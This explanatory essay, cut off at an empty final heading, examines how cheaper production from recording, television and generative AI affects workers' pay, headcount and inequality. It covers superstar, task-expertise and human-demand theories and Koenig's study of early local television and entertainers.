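# What happens to the value of creative and professional labour when technology makes production cheaper

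## How the value of an occupation's labour is measured

Many technologies lower the cost of work that people once did by hand or in person. Sound recording lets one performance reach millions of listeners, online booking lets travellers buy flights without an agent, and digital cameras let amateurs take pictures that once required a professional. Since late 2022, generative AI, software that produces text, images and music on request, has made writing, illustration and translation cheaper too. In each trade some people and firms still earn a great deal, occasionally far more than anyone in it did before. Economists and commentators disagree about what that success implies for everyone else in the occupation. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "value" to mean several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

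### The dispute

Optimists often cite musicians and travel agents. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists both among the jobs that have survived predictions of their end. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, begins *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (February 2026) with the player piano, which dates from 1895. Over 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time back to 1850. Ozimek notes that bars still pay bad bands to play, although recordings of the best concerts cost next to nothing, and he infers a lasting demand for human contact. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a similar argument about travel agencies in its newsletter *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. The newsletter quotes the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that travel agencies' payrolls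 had halved since 2000 while average pay at the remaining agencies caught up with the rest of the private sector. Such agencies are residual firms, the businesses that remain and prosper in a trade after technology has removed much of its work.

Critics reply that survivors are a poor guide to the rest. One reader of the EIG essay pointed out that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times but the number of musicians only two and a half times, which leaves roughly half as many musicians per head. Another asked what had happened to musicians' median income after inflation, which the essay doesn't report. City AM's *The economics of superstars* contrasts Taylor Swift's billion-dollar fortune with the pay of most people in the music industry, who earn less than the national average. Rushton's *S is for superstars* mentions the familiar report that the median artist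 earns well under a poverty wage.

These claims are mostly compatible. Ozimek's headcount is good evidence for his main claim, that a job can survive a machine able to do it, but much weaker evidence about pay. He accepts that competition from AI could push the value of some workers' output below the lowest wage they would take. Headcount and pay diverge especially widely in the arts, and *Creators' Income Situation in the Digital Age* (Cuntz, 2018) explains why in a review of earlier research. The economist David Throsby modelled artists as people who would rather spend more hours on their art than have higher pay or more leisure. In his model, they take other jobs until they can cover their living costs and spend the remaining time on art. Spouses' earnings and family money can also cover those costs. If this is roughly right, the number of musicians can hold steady, or grow, while music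 pays them less.

The critics' figures are also incomplete, because they give the median at only one date. A low median shows that most artists earn little, but they may have earned just as little before. Showing that technology made them poorer requires comparing their earnings over time.

A single occupation is also weak evidence for a general claim about technology and work. In a 2022 article, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers about automation often cite as doomed. It cautioned that each example covers only a small part of the workforce, and that people with the same job title can do very different work. Software that replaces accountants who fill in tax returns, for instance, may not affect other accountants. The Bureau's data also gave little support to the idea that job losses in the cited occupations were speeding up. The article was aimed at pessimists,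 but its caution applies equally to optimists who pick an occupation that has survived.

### What "labour value" can mean

The value of labour, in its most direct sense, is its price, or what a worker is paid per hour or per piece. Suppose an illustrator sells 100 drawings a year at $400 each and later, with better software, sells 200 at $200 each. The price of a drawing has halved, but the illustrator's income is still $40,000. Whether customers buy the extra 100 drawings depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

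Median earnings are the earnings of the worker in the middle, with half the occupation above and half below. Mean earnings are the total divided by the number of workers, so one enormous income can raise the mean a long way without touching the median. The wage bill is all the labour income earned in the occupation in a year, and it follows from the definition of a mean that

wage bill = number of workers × mean earnings.

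An occupation's wage bill equals its number of workers multiplied by their mean earnings, which people often forget when they quote average pay. If half the workers leave, mean earnings must double to keep the wage bill the same.

The top share is the fraction of an occupation's total income that goes to its highest earners, such as the top 1 percent. It tends to be large in occupations with a superstar effect, where one performer can serve a huge market, so small differences in talent or popularity lead to very large differences in income.

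Industry revenue is what customers spend, and workers receive only some of it, so record sales can recover even if musicians' pay does not. The labour share is the proportion of revenue that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, rights or platforms. It can also be measured as a proportion of value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in materials and services.

An invented occupation of 100 people shows the differences. At first, 99 earn $40,000 a year each and one, the star, earns $400,000. A new technology then lets the star serve a far larger market. Forty people leave the occupation, the star's earnings rise to $2 million a year, and the other 59 earn $30,000 each.

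| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Wage bill | $4.36 million | $3.77 million | −13.5% |
| Mean earnings | $43,600 | $62,833 | +44% |
| Median earnings | $40,000 | $30,000 | −25% |
| Top earner's income | $400,000 | $2 million | fivefold |
| Top earner's share of the wage bill | 9% | 53% | +44 points |
| Income of everyone else in the trade | $3.96 million | $1.77 million | −55% |

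Average pay in this trade rose 44 percent while the typical worker's pay fell 25 percent, so accurate figures can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic account. Revenue adds another source of disagreement. If customers spent $8 million before and $10 million after, the industry's revenue grew 25 percent while labour's share of it fell from about 55 to 38 percent.

The wage bill comes closest of these measures to the total value of an occupation's labour, because it reflects both the number of people who left and the pay of those who stayed. It can mislead on its own, however. The 13.5 percent fall in the example looks mild only because one person's gain of $1.6 million offsets most of what the others lost, so the wage bill should be reported with the median or with the total excluding the top earners. Someone deciding whether to train for the trade would care most about the median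 and the chance of being among the 40 who leave.

### When the group itself changes

A group's median or average pay can also change because workers enter or leave the group, even if nobody's pay changes. Economists call this a composition effect. For example, if five workers earn $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $40,000, their median pay is $30,000. If the two lowest-paid workers leave, the median rises by nearly 17 percent to $35,000, but the total wage bill falls from $150,000 to $105,000.

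The median can also fall without anyone taking a cut. If the five stay and two beginners join them at $20,000 each, it falls to $25,000. This matters for creative work because cheap tools let more people in. Cuntz points out that a count of the new songs, books and films that surged after digitisation cannot show whether established creators became more productive or more people began to create. If more people began to create, median earnings could fall even if every established creator earned as much as before.

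A rising median in a shrinking occupation may therefore overstate how well workers have fared under the technology, and a falling median in a growing one may understate it. The cleanest remedy is to track the same people whether or not they stay in the occupation. Suppose the two who left the group of five now earn $15,000 and $18,000 in other work. Mean earnings within the occupation have risen from $30,000 to $35,000, but the mean for the original five has fallen to $27,600.

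### What earnings data leave out

Researchers can seldom do that with the usual sources, which have other gaps too. Most US figures on pay by occupation come from surveys of employers or households.

The main employer survey is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (OEWS). According to the Bureau's *Technical Notes for May 2024 OEWS Estimates*, it covers wage and salary jobs outside most of farming and omits the self-employed, along with owners and partners of unincorporated firms. It therefore doesn't count a novelist, or a wedding photographer who works alone. The omission hardly matters for a factory trade, but it matters more for creators and travel agents, because Cuntz reports high rates of self-employment and freelancing among creators and the Bureau describes many travel agents as self-employed.

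The survey also measures very high pay poorly. In the rounds from November 2019 to May 2020, private employers placed each worker in one of twelve pay bands, and the highest band covered all pay from $239,200 a year upward. The star of the invented occupation would be in that band at both $400,000 and $2 million, so the employer's answer would not show the fivefold gain.

For most jobs, the Bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080, the hours in a full working year. It therefore counts a photographer on $25 an hour as earning $52,000 a year, even if they work only 20 hours a week and earn $26,000. For some entertainers, who rarely work full time all year, the Bureau publishes only the hourly wage, so calculating their wage bill also requires knowing their hours. Each set of estimates also pools three years of data, which makes sudden changes harder to see. For example,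 five of the six survey rounds behind the May 2020 figures predate the pandemic.

Household surveys include the self-employed because they collect answers from people rather than firms. They also count people, while employer surveys count jobs, so the totals can differ considerably. Ozimek notes that the Bureau reports 2.3 million jobs for waiters, while the American Community Survey, a large household survey, reports only 1.9 million waiters, partly because some people wait tables in two places. Comparing one year's figure from one source with another year's from the other may therefore show a large rise or fall that never happened.

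Household surveys generally classify people by their main job alone, which is a weakness for measuring creative work. A teacher who plays at weddings on Saturdays is counted as a teacher, so estimates of musicians' earnings leave out the wedding money. The American Community Survey also has the reverse error, because its earnings figure covers all of a person's jobs. If a guitarist earns a third of their income tending bar, that money is counted as a musician's earnings. The Census Bureau also caps or masks the highest incomes in the files it releases, to protect people's identities, which hides much of the share of income that goes to top earners. Published series can be narrower still. The *Employed full time* series for travel agents on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, draws on a household survey but includes only full-time wage and salary workers, which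 excludes the self-employed.

Almost none of these sources follow people who leave an occupation. The Bureau's survey of displaced workers is a partial exception, and a reader of the a16z newsletter cited it against the newsletter's cheerful account of former travel agents. By that reader's figures, 65.5 percent of people who had lost long-held jobs were working again in January 2024, 16.1 percent were unemployed and 18.2 percent had left the workforce. These figures cover displaced workers in general, so they do not isolate the effect of technology or the experience of any one trade, and those working again may earn much less than before. Still, a16z offers weaker evidence for its statement that the agents found work elsewhere, which it bases on the share of the whole population in employment.

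### Comparing one year with another

Comparisons over time have to adjust for inflation, and amounts adjusted this way are said to be in real terms. If median pay rises from $40,000 to $44,000 while prices rise 25 percent, the new pay buys what $35,200 bought at the start, a real cut of 12 percent. Many published series, including the FRED one, are in unadjusted dollars.

Another measure is pay relative to other workers. Tedeschi uses it for travel agencies, and Cuntz uses it for his main result, which draws on household surveys from several countries, German insurance records and surveys of US arts graduates. Creators' pay matched or exceeded general trends, though evidence on its distribution differed between countries. This is evidence against the view that the internet steadily impoverished creators. But Cuntz counts creators' relative position as improved even when they only lost less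 than others did, so some of them may have become poorer in real terms. The study also predates generative AI.

Even a well-measured fall in real pay does not show what caused it. Readers of Ozimek's essay, for example, argued over whether live music is a "normal good", one that people buy more of as they grow richer. One asked why, if it is, Americans hired fewer musicians per head as they got so much richer. The other side replied that at any given moment richer people do buy more live music, just as they bought more horses in 1880 and still do. But it added that recordings arrived during the same decades that incomes rose, so a single trend line combines the effects of both.

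Difference-in-differences is a common way to separate a technology's effect on pay from other influences. A researcher compares the change in places or groups reached by the technology with the change in those not reached. Suppose performers' pay falls from $40,000 to $34,000 in towns that get a new technology and from $40,000 to $38,000 in towns that do not. The $2,000 fall in the second set of towns is taken to reflect everything else affecting pay, so the estimated effect of the technology is a loss of $4,000, not $6,000. The method assumes that pay in both sets of towns would have moved in parallel without the technology. It understates the loss if performers who lose work in the towns with the technology look for it in the other towns and push pay down there.

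## What economic theory predicts when production becomes cheaper

A change in pay is easier to interpret when compared with the effect the technology was predicted to have. Economists have several such predictions, and for some occupations, some predict that pay will rise while others predict that it will fall. The simplest prediction starts with how much more customers buy when the price falls.

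### Spending and hours after a fall in price

If the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, the quantity that customers buy is proportional to price^(−e). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price^(1 − e). If the price halves and e is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more and their spending falls to 0.71 of its old level. If e is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and their spending rises to 1.41 times its old level. If e is 1, their spending doesn't change.

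Hours of work change in the same proportion as spending if the price falls only because workers produce more per hour, hourly pay stays the same, and employers pass the whole saving on to customers. Under these conditions, if illustrators become twice as fast, the price of a drawing halves. With e at 0.5, they sell 1.41 times as many drawings and work 0.71 times the old hours. With e at 1.5, they sell 2.83 times as many and work 1.41 times the old hours, so a labour-saving tool can increase employment in the trade that uses it.

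When the lower price comes from a machine, a platform or a stock of copies, part of what buyers spend goes to its owner. Suppose buyers used to pay illustrators $400 each for 100 drawings. A platform now sells drawings at $200, keeps $120 for its software and pays an illustrator $80 to correct each one. If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.5, sales rise to 283 drawings and spending rises from $40,000 to about $56,600, but illustrators receive only about $22,600, 43 percent less than before. They would need 71 percent of the spending to earn their original $40,000. Copies are the extreme case, because a record company can sell a song to another million listeners without any more work from the singer. The singer's income then grows only to the extent that a contract or the law provides a royalty.

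Elasticities are rarely constant in practice, and they depend on whether people find new uses for the cheaper product. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives farming as a case where new uses ran out. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers were in agriculture, compared with less than 2 percent now. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and retailing, which machines have improved much less. Oil, by contrast, gained new uses, as the economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). It was once a lamp fuel, but people began using it for cars, jet engines and plastics, and its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold.

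Baumol's cost disease is the shift of spending towards whatever machines do badly. AI Frontiers draws the hopeful conclusion that if machines are vastly better than people at a task, its price collapses and customers have more to spend on things that still need people. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person is worse for workers. If it undercuts them by 5 percent and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, customers buy less than 3 percent more, and almost all the money they used to pay the workers now goes to the machine's owner.

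This argument is about workers in general, however, so it doesn't show that those whose products become cheaper will benefit. Real income per American worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, but nearly all American workers now earn their income outside farming. Similarly, a collapse in the price of illustrations could make nurses and plumbers better off while ruining illustrators.

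### Superstars

Elasticity helps predict a trade's total income but not how its members divide it. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explained that the division can be very unequal when two conditions hold. Customers must regard talents as imperfect substitutes, so that several mediocre concerts don't make up for missing an excellent one. Reproduction must also be cheap enough for the best performer to serve a far larger audience at little extra cost.

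Rushton illustrates the theory with plumbers and violinists. A town's best plumber can charge somewhat more than the others but can do only one job at a time, so plumbers' earnings differ moderately. The violinist Joshua Bell can record the Brahms concerto once and sell the recording to millions. For most listeners, the time they spend on a recording matters more than its price, so they have little reason to save a few dollars by choosing a lesser version.

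Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a later version of the theory, known as an assignment model, that yields predictions about pay. Performers differ in talent t, theatres differ in size s, and each theatre hires one performer. The theatre's revenue is

revenue = π(st)^(1/φ),

where π is the price of a unit of entertainment and φ reflects how costly it is to operate at a large scale. A lower φ makes large scale easier. Koenig calls a fall in φ scale-related technical change, meaning technology that lets one worker or firm serve many more customers at little extra cost.

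Talent and theatre size both follow Pareto distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. A performer whose talent is in the top fraction p has talent p^(−β), and the theatre at the same rank has size p^(−α). The best performer works in the largest theatre, because talent adds the most revenue there. Theatres compete for performers, so a slightly more talented performer earns more by exactly the extra revenue that the extra talent brings in. Adding up these steps through the ranking gives

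pay = π × β/(α + β) × p^(−(α + β)/φ).

Suppose the two shape parameters, α and β, sum to 0.5. When φ is 1, the performer at the top 0.1 percent position earns 10 times (100^0.5) as much as the one at the top 10 percent position. If φ falls to 0.8 while everyone's talent stays the same, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and the ratio to about 18.

If the number of performers stays fixed, the same formula implies that the share of income going to the top 1 percent rises from 10 to about 18 percent, and median pay falls from 71 to 58 percent of mean pay. If the wage bill doesn't change, the median performer earns 18 percent less. The wage bill would have to grow by 22 percent to keep median pay where it was.

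In this model, performers as a group keep the same share of revenue, β/(α + β), whatever happens to φ. A technology that only makes large scale easier to reach therefore leaves the labour share unchanged. If it also makes the largest venues or platforms much larger relative to the rest, α rises and the owners' share grows.

Koenig derives four predictions for a fall in φ:

- More performers earn extremely high incomes.
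- Incomes spread out within the top group too, because the number of performers grows fastest at the highest pay levels.
- Middle-paid jobs become scarcer.
- Some performers leave, because they can now earn more in other work.

Growth and widening at the top follow from the change in scale, but the losses lower down also depend on demand. When performers can reach larger audiences more easily, the supply of entertainment rises and its price, π, falls. If customers respond by buying much more, π falls only a little and middling performers may keep their jobs. Koenig's proof that middle-paid jobs decline therefore requires demand to be sufficiently inelastic. The prediction about exit also becomes less clear with trade between towns, because a town whose shows attract viewers from neighbouring towns may lose no jobs while its neighbours do. Koenig also notes that low-paid jobs may multiply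 where performers don't leave.

Standard models of skill-biased technical change, in which technology raises demand for educated workers, don't easily produce this pattern. They usually divide workers into two skill groups and treat everyone within a group as interchangeable, so they can't explain why the highest earners pull away from those just below them. They also don't easily produce outright losses of pay and employment. Economists can make the models fit by adding more skill groups or by assuming that technology helps the most productive workers most. Koenig objects that adding groups makes the model impossible to falsify, and that the assumption about productive workers presupposes the conclusion. Koenig's evidence from the spread of local television fits the superstar predictions.

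Even when Rosen's conditions hold, a star may not become rich. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) illustrates this objection, made by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, with two artists and two customers. Each customer would pay $1 for the weaker artist's work and $2 for the better artist's. Without copying, each artist serves one customer, and together they earn $3. Once copying is free, the better artist could try to sell to both customers at $1.50 each, but the weaker artist could then win them both by charging 25 cents. The better artist can therefore charge each customer only $1 and earns $2, the same as before. The weaker artist earns nothing, and the customers gain because each pays $1 for work they value at $2.

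This result depends on the market being tiny. With 1,000 customers and the same two artists, the better one could charge each customer $1 and earn $1,000. But the example shows that competition limits what a star can charge, however large the audience. If several artists are equally good, the one who captures the market can charge only enough to cover costs, so in Rosen's theory a rich star must be noticeably better than the next-best artist.

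### Stars without better talent

Moshe Adler proposed a different explanation in 1985, in which stars need no more talent than many artists who fail. People enjoy art more as they learn about it, and they learn partly by talking with friends and reading the press. Both are easier when the artist is popular, so people prefer artists whom others follow. At the start they choose among equally good artists more or less at random. One artist gains a few more followers, which attracts others, and the small lead can grow into stardom. Artists also try to create that lead with publicity or by buying copies of their own books.

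An equally talented newcomer can't overcome such a lead by charging less, because buyers would still have nobody to discuss the music with. A star can therefore be very popular and very rich without being more talented, which competition would prevent in Rosen's theory. Audiences may also mistake popularity for quality, since they know the star's work well and barely know the newcomer's.

The evidence on the two theories is suggestive at best, mainly because artistic talent is hard to measure. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records, but that sales differed far less than the voices did. Rosen's theory predicts that sales would differ more. Günther Schulze replied that harmonic quality may be a poor measure of artistry in rock or folk. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that record sales follow the pattern a snowballing process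 would produce, but Schulze pointed out that choices based on talent could produce the same pattern.

The best test that Adler reports comes from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, where the organisers draw the order of performance at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affected the results, and that pianists who did well went on to greater success. Luck evidently matters among excellent pianists, but the finding is much weaker evidence about the gap between excellent and ordinary ones. A prize could also help a career by bringing engagements, not only by giving listeners a common favourite.

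Rushton now considers Chris Anderson's "long tail" prediction a failed forecast, despite finding it persuasive at the time. In his 2004 *Wired* essay "The Long Tail", Anderson predicted that niche artists would reach their scattered fans online and make a decent living, which seemed likely to weaken stardom. Rushton argues that recommendation software leads people to obscure work but sends many of them to the same obscure work, and that people still treat popularity as a sign that something deserves their time. Rushton gives no figures, but the explanation is close to Adler's.

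Most performers earn little under either theory. Those who lose their audiences are less talented than those who keep them where Rosen is right, but many are just as good where Adler is right. In that case, a star's income is poor evidence of what another performer with the same skill can earn.

Neither theory determines how many people stay in the trade. Koenig's model predicts exit, but higher earnings at the top can also attract people. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that stars' incomes attract too many hopefuls, who give up other earnings and sometimes their education. Rosen doubted that this matters much, because people soon learn their chances and quit. In Glenn MacDonald's model of rising stars, newcomers who perform badly also drop out, and audiences pay more for performers with a good record. Rushton agrees with Frank and Cook, and expects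 a steady supply of people who accept low pay while they wait for success. Such hopes, like the devotion to art in Throsby's model, could keep the number of people in a trade steady while their median income falls.

### Which tasks the machine takes over

Superstar theory applies poorly to bookkeepers and warehouse staff, who have no mass audience. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on ordinary occupations depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many.

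One model ranks tasks on a single scale of expertise and assumes that people can do only tasks at or below their own level. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the ones that machines don't. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for the job, and the workers who still qualify become more productive and earn more. If software instead takes over the expert tasks, people who lacked the old skill can enter the occupation, which lowers pay for those already in it.

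Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk whose work computers transformed. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the skilled part of the job, such as tracking stock and computing prices, and left mostly counting and shelving. The last column below is the number of workers multiplied by hourly pay, a rough guide to the wage bill if hours per worker didn't change much.

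| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change in workers × pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 | +139% |

Accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent, but so many jobs disappeared that the occupation's total earnings fell slightly. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13 percent, while that occupation's total earnings more than doubled.

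The pattern extends well beyond these two. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks 303 occupations had lost and gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a particular field. They found that wages rose by 18 percent where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between occupations. Employment tended to fall in such occupations and to rise where the required expertise fell. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

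The number of US taxi drivers rose by 209 percent between 2000 and 2018, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026). The increase fits the theory, since satellite navigation spread in those years and made knowledge of a city's streets less necessary. However, ride-hailing apps also changed how customers found and paid for a ride.

Demand could also explain some of these changes. Autor and Thompson's model assumes an elasticity above 1, but they acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs may have declined because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Online retail probably increased the need for inventory clerks, regardless of the effect of scanners. Accounting clerks' average pay may also have risen partly because the least skilled clerks left.

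The effect of new technology on creative workers depends largely on whether it takes over the expert part of their job. Drawing is an illustrator's central skill, so software that draws opens illustration to people who can't. For an art director who sketches only to explain an idea, the same software takes over a minor task. Autor and Thompson use the example of proofreading, which is a minor task for a professor but a skilled one for an editorial assistant. They also warn that the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise has lost its value.

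In the bleakest future some economists consider, machines become so capable and cheap that human expertise earns nothing. These economists think people would still find paid work then, because customers want a person to provide certain things.

### The demand for human work

*What will be scarce?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, gives a detailed version of this argument. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) reports that he published it in April 2026 and had just become "Director of AGI Economics" at Google DeepMind. Imas argues that machines make standard goods cheap, which raises real incomes, and that richer people spend more of their money on things valued partly for their human element. He calls this the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art and craft.

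Household spending data support Imas's argument. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research by Danial Lashkari and two colleagues, which attributes over 75 percent of historical shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He adds that people want what others can't have and that this desire is hard to satisfy, and his experiments on buyers support this. He concludes that labour's share of the whole economy may shrink, but he expects it to remain substantial.

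Trammell shows in Forethought's essay that even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work, and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not an elasticity. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But people eventually tire of machine-made goods, whose price then falls faster than their quantity rises. If L stays at 1, human work receives about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The mechanism is the one that shrank farming's share of the economy, with machine-made goods in place of food.

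Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, because the example assumes that no new machine-made goods are invented. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of that income, mostly because people invented cars, telephones and other things to buy. Wages in the US arts, entertainment and recreation sector total less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Land, natural resources and goods under patent or copyright can also stay scarce, so the money may go to their owners instead of to workers. Human work also takes time to enjoy, so someone with a better way to spend the evening may skip even a free concert.

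The history of musicians counts against the more hopeful version of the argument. Ozimek's EIG essay relies on their survival, but the number of musicians per head roughly halved while Americans grew far richer. Ozimek concedes that cinema musicians lost out. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised sound to feature films in 1927, the Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", but cinemas replaced their musicians anyway. Readers of the essay disputed whether live music is a normal good, and one argued that even if it is, a taste for human performance didn't protect the performers from a cheap substitute.

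Imas answers that artisans declined because most households were still poor enough to prefer a cheap machine-made shirt or chair, and that people with plenty of cheap goods will turn back to human-made ones. Trammell replied in the comments on the Imas essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on artisans and performers since the Dark Ages, yet societies have since become hundreds of times richer and still spend a share close to zero on performers. He concludes that how today's rich spend is a poor guide to a richer future, when there will be new things to buy. The historical record favours Trammell on performers. His point is weaker for nursing and teaching, which are already large employers, although people have needed human nurses and teachers for their abilities as well as their company.

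Even a strong preference for human work doesn't determine which people earn the money. A Joshua Bell recording is human work, and it competes with every local violinist. If customers mainly care that a person made the music, copies can satisfy them, and a few stars may take most of the income. If they want the performer in the room, each performer can serve only a limited audience, and earnings should be spread more evenly, as they are among plumbers. Trammell allows for the first case, noting that labour's share of income could hold up only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink relative to the economy.

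### The predictions compared

The table applies each theory to an occupation whose output has become cheaper. "Open" marks a measure that the theory doesn't determine.

| Theory | Headcount | Median earnings | Top share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity below 1, with workers keeping their share of spending | Falls | Open | Open | Falls |
| Demand elasticity above 1, with workers keeping their share of spending | Rises | Open | Open | Rises |
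| Superstars (Rosen, Koenig) | Falls if demand is inelastic enough | Falls relative to the mean; falls outright if demand is inelastic enough | Rises | Moves with revenue |
| Shared popularity (Adler) | Open | Low, even among the very talented | High | Open |
| Automation of simple tasks (Autor and Thompson) | Falls | Rises | Open | Can rise or fall |
| Automation of expert tasks (Autor and Thompson) | Rises | Falls | Open | Can rise or fall |
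| Preference for human work (Imas, Ozimek) | Holds up where customers want a person present | Open | Lower for work in person, higher for copies | Grows as customers get richer, unless new goods draw the money away |

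## A natural experiment with television and local entertainers

Superstar theory is hard to test because most technologies arrive everywhere at about the same time or go first to places that are already doing well. But in the 1940s, television reached some American cities several years before others, and federal licensing rules largely decided which cities came first. Entertainers in those cities gained a far larger audience while those elsewhere still performed in halls. Koenig used this staggered arrival to test the theory.

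### Local stations and local stars

Early television stations had to make most of their own programmes live and near their antennas. Koenig explained in an early draft that relaying a show between cities was difficult, filmed copies looked poor, and federal rules required a station's main studio to be in the community it served. Sixty-two stations were on the air in 1949, in about 5 percent of the country's local labour markets. Before television, live shows reached 1,165 people on average, while the median station could reach around 75,000 households.

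One beneficiary was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played in a jewelled turban several days a week on a Los Angeles station. Readers of the local TV guide voted him the local performer who most deserved national fame.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places got television stations first, so a good year for local entertainers couldn't make a station arrive sooner. In 1948 the FCC found that an error in its model of how signals travel had allowed neighbouring stations to interfere with each other, and it stopped issuing licences until 1952. As a result, some places that were next in line had no television at the time of the 1950 census. Koenig identified them from old licensing records. If entertainers' pay had changed in those places too, the cause would have to be something other than television.

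The videotape recorder, launched in 1956, provided another check. It made recorded shows look almost as good as live ones, and filming moved to Los Angeles and New York. If local filming had created local stars, the effect should have faded when filming left.

### The comparison

Koenig used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to follow 722 local labour markets, each made up of a town or city and its commuting area. The data cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and a category for other entertainers. The difference-in-differences equation is

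Y = α(m) + δ(o,t) + βTV(m,t) + γX(m,t) + error,

where Y is an outcome for occupation o in market m and year t. The term α(m) captures permanent differences between markets, and δ(o,t) captures anything that affected an occupation across the whole country in a given year. TV is the number of stations filming locally, X contains control variables, and β is the effect of one more station.

The main outcome is the share of entertainers whose wages were in the top 1 percent of all US wages, which meant at least $8,050 in the 1950 census. Koenig divided the number of these entertainers by a fixed average number of entertainers, not the number in each market, so that the share would not rise simply because badly paid performers left.

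### Gains at the top and losses below

Each local station raised the share of entertainers in the national top 1 percent of earners by 4.14 percentage points, nearly doubling it from about 4.5 percent. Entertainers' pay rose by much less than the share who were very highly paid. The table gives the main estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from Koenig's standard errors.

| Effect of one local station | Estimate | 95% interval |
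|---|---|---|
| Share of entertainers in the US top 1 percent | +4.14 points | +1.7 to +6.6 points |
| Pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers | +20% | +3% to +40% |
| Income share of the top 0.1 percent of entertainers | +97% | +36% to +186% |
| Income share of the top 1 percent of entertainers | +57% | +24% to +98% |
| Income share of the top 10 percent of entertainers | +26% | +12% to +42% |

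The income shares are less certain than the intervals suggest, because Koenig had to estimate them by assuming that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution. In a smaller sample of places that had stations or narrowly missed getting them, the top 1 percent's share rose by 38 percent.

The gains shrank quickly below the very top. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of US wages rose by about half, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Television reduced the number of entertainers between the 25th and 90th percentiles, while the number of low-paid entertainers grew. The paper doesn't estimate the median entertainer's pay, but it likely fell, given the shift from middling to low pay.

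Several checks support the view that television caused the gains at the top. There were no similar gains in places where the FCC had blocked stations, or among doctors, engineers and managers in places that got stations. By the 1970 census, the gap between places with and without early stations had closed. Pandit never won a national audience and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings. Television was still making stars, but they worked in the national filming hubs, where top incomes grew quickly.

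The results fit less well when Koenig grouped the data by state. The gap almost vanished in 1960 but reappeared in 1970, perhaps because some states with many early stations also contained the new hubs. The census first asked about wages in 1940, so it has only one measurement from before television. Koenig added tax records from 1916 and found no significant earlier trend, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

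### Jobs lost wherever people could watch

Television signals often reached towns where no filming took place. Entertainers there faced competition from television but could not appear on it locally, so Koenig measured employment wherever a signal arrived and found that the number of entertainers fell by about 13 percent. The American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023) gives the same figure in its summary of the published paper.

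This evidence is weaker than the evidence on top pay. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 1 percent to a loss of about 25 percent, and adding demographic controls makes the estimate slightly smaller and no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Blocked stations had no detectable effect on employment, but that estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall of about 11 percent. The introduction of videotape doesn't provide a useful test either, because stations kept broadcasting after they stopped filming locally.

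Spending at county fairs supports the explanation. In the early draft, Koenig found that each additional channel cut takings from grandstand shows by about 6 percent, while spending on rides and sweets held up. People were apparently giving up the entertainment most like television.

### Who received the gains

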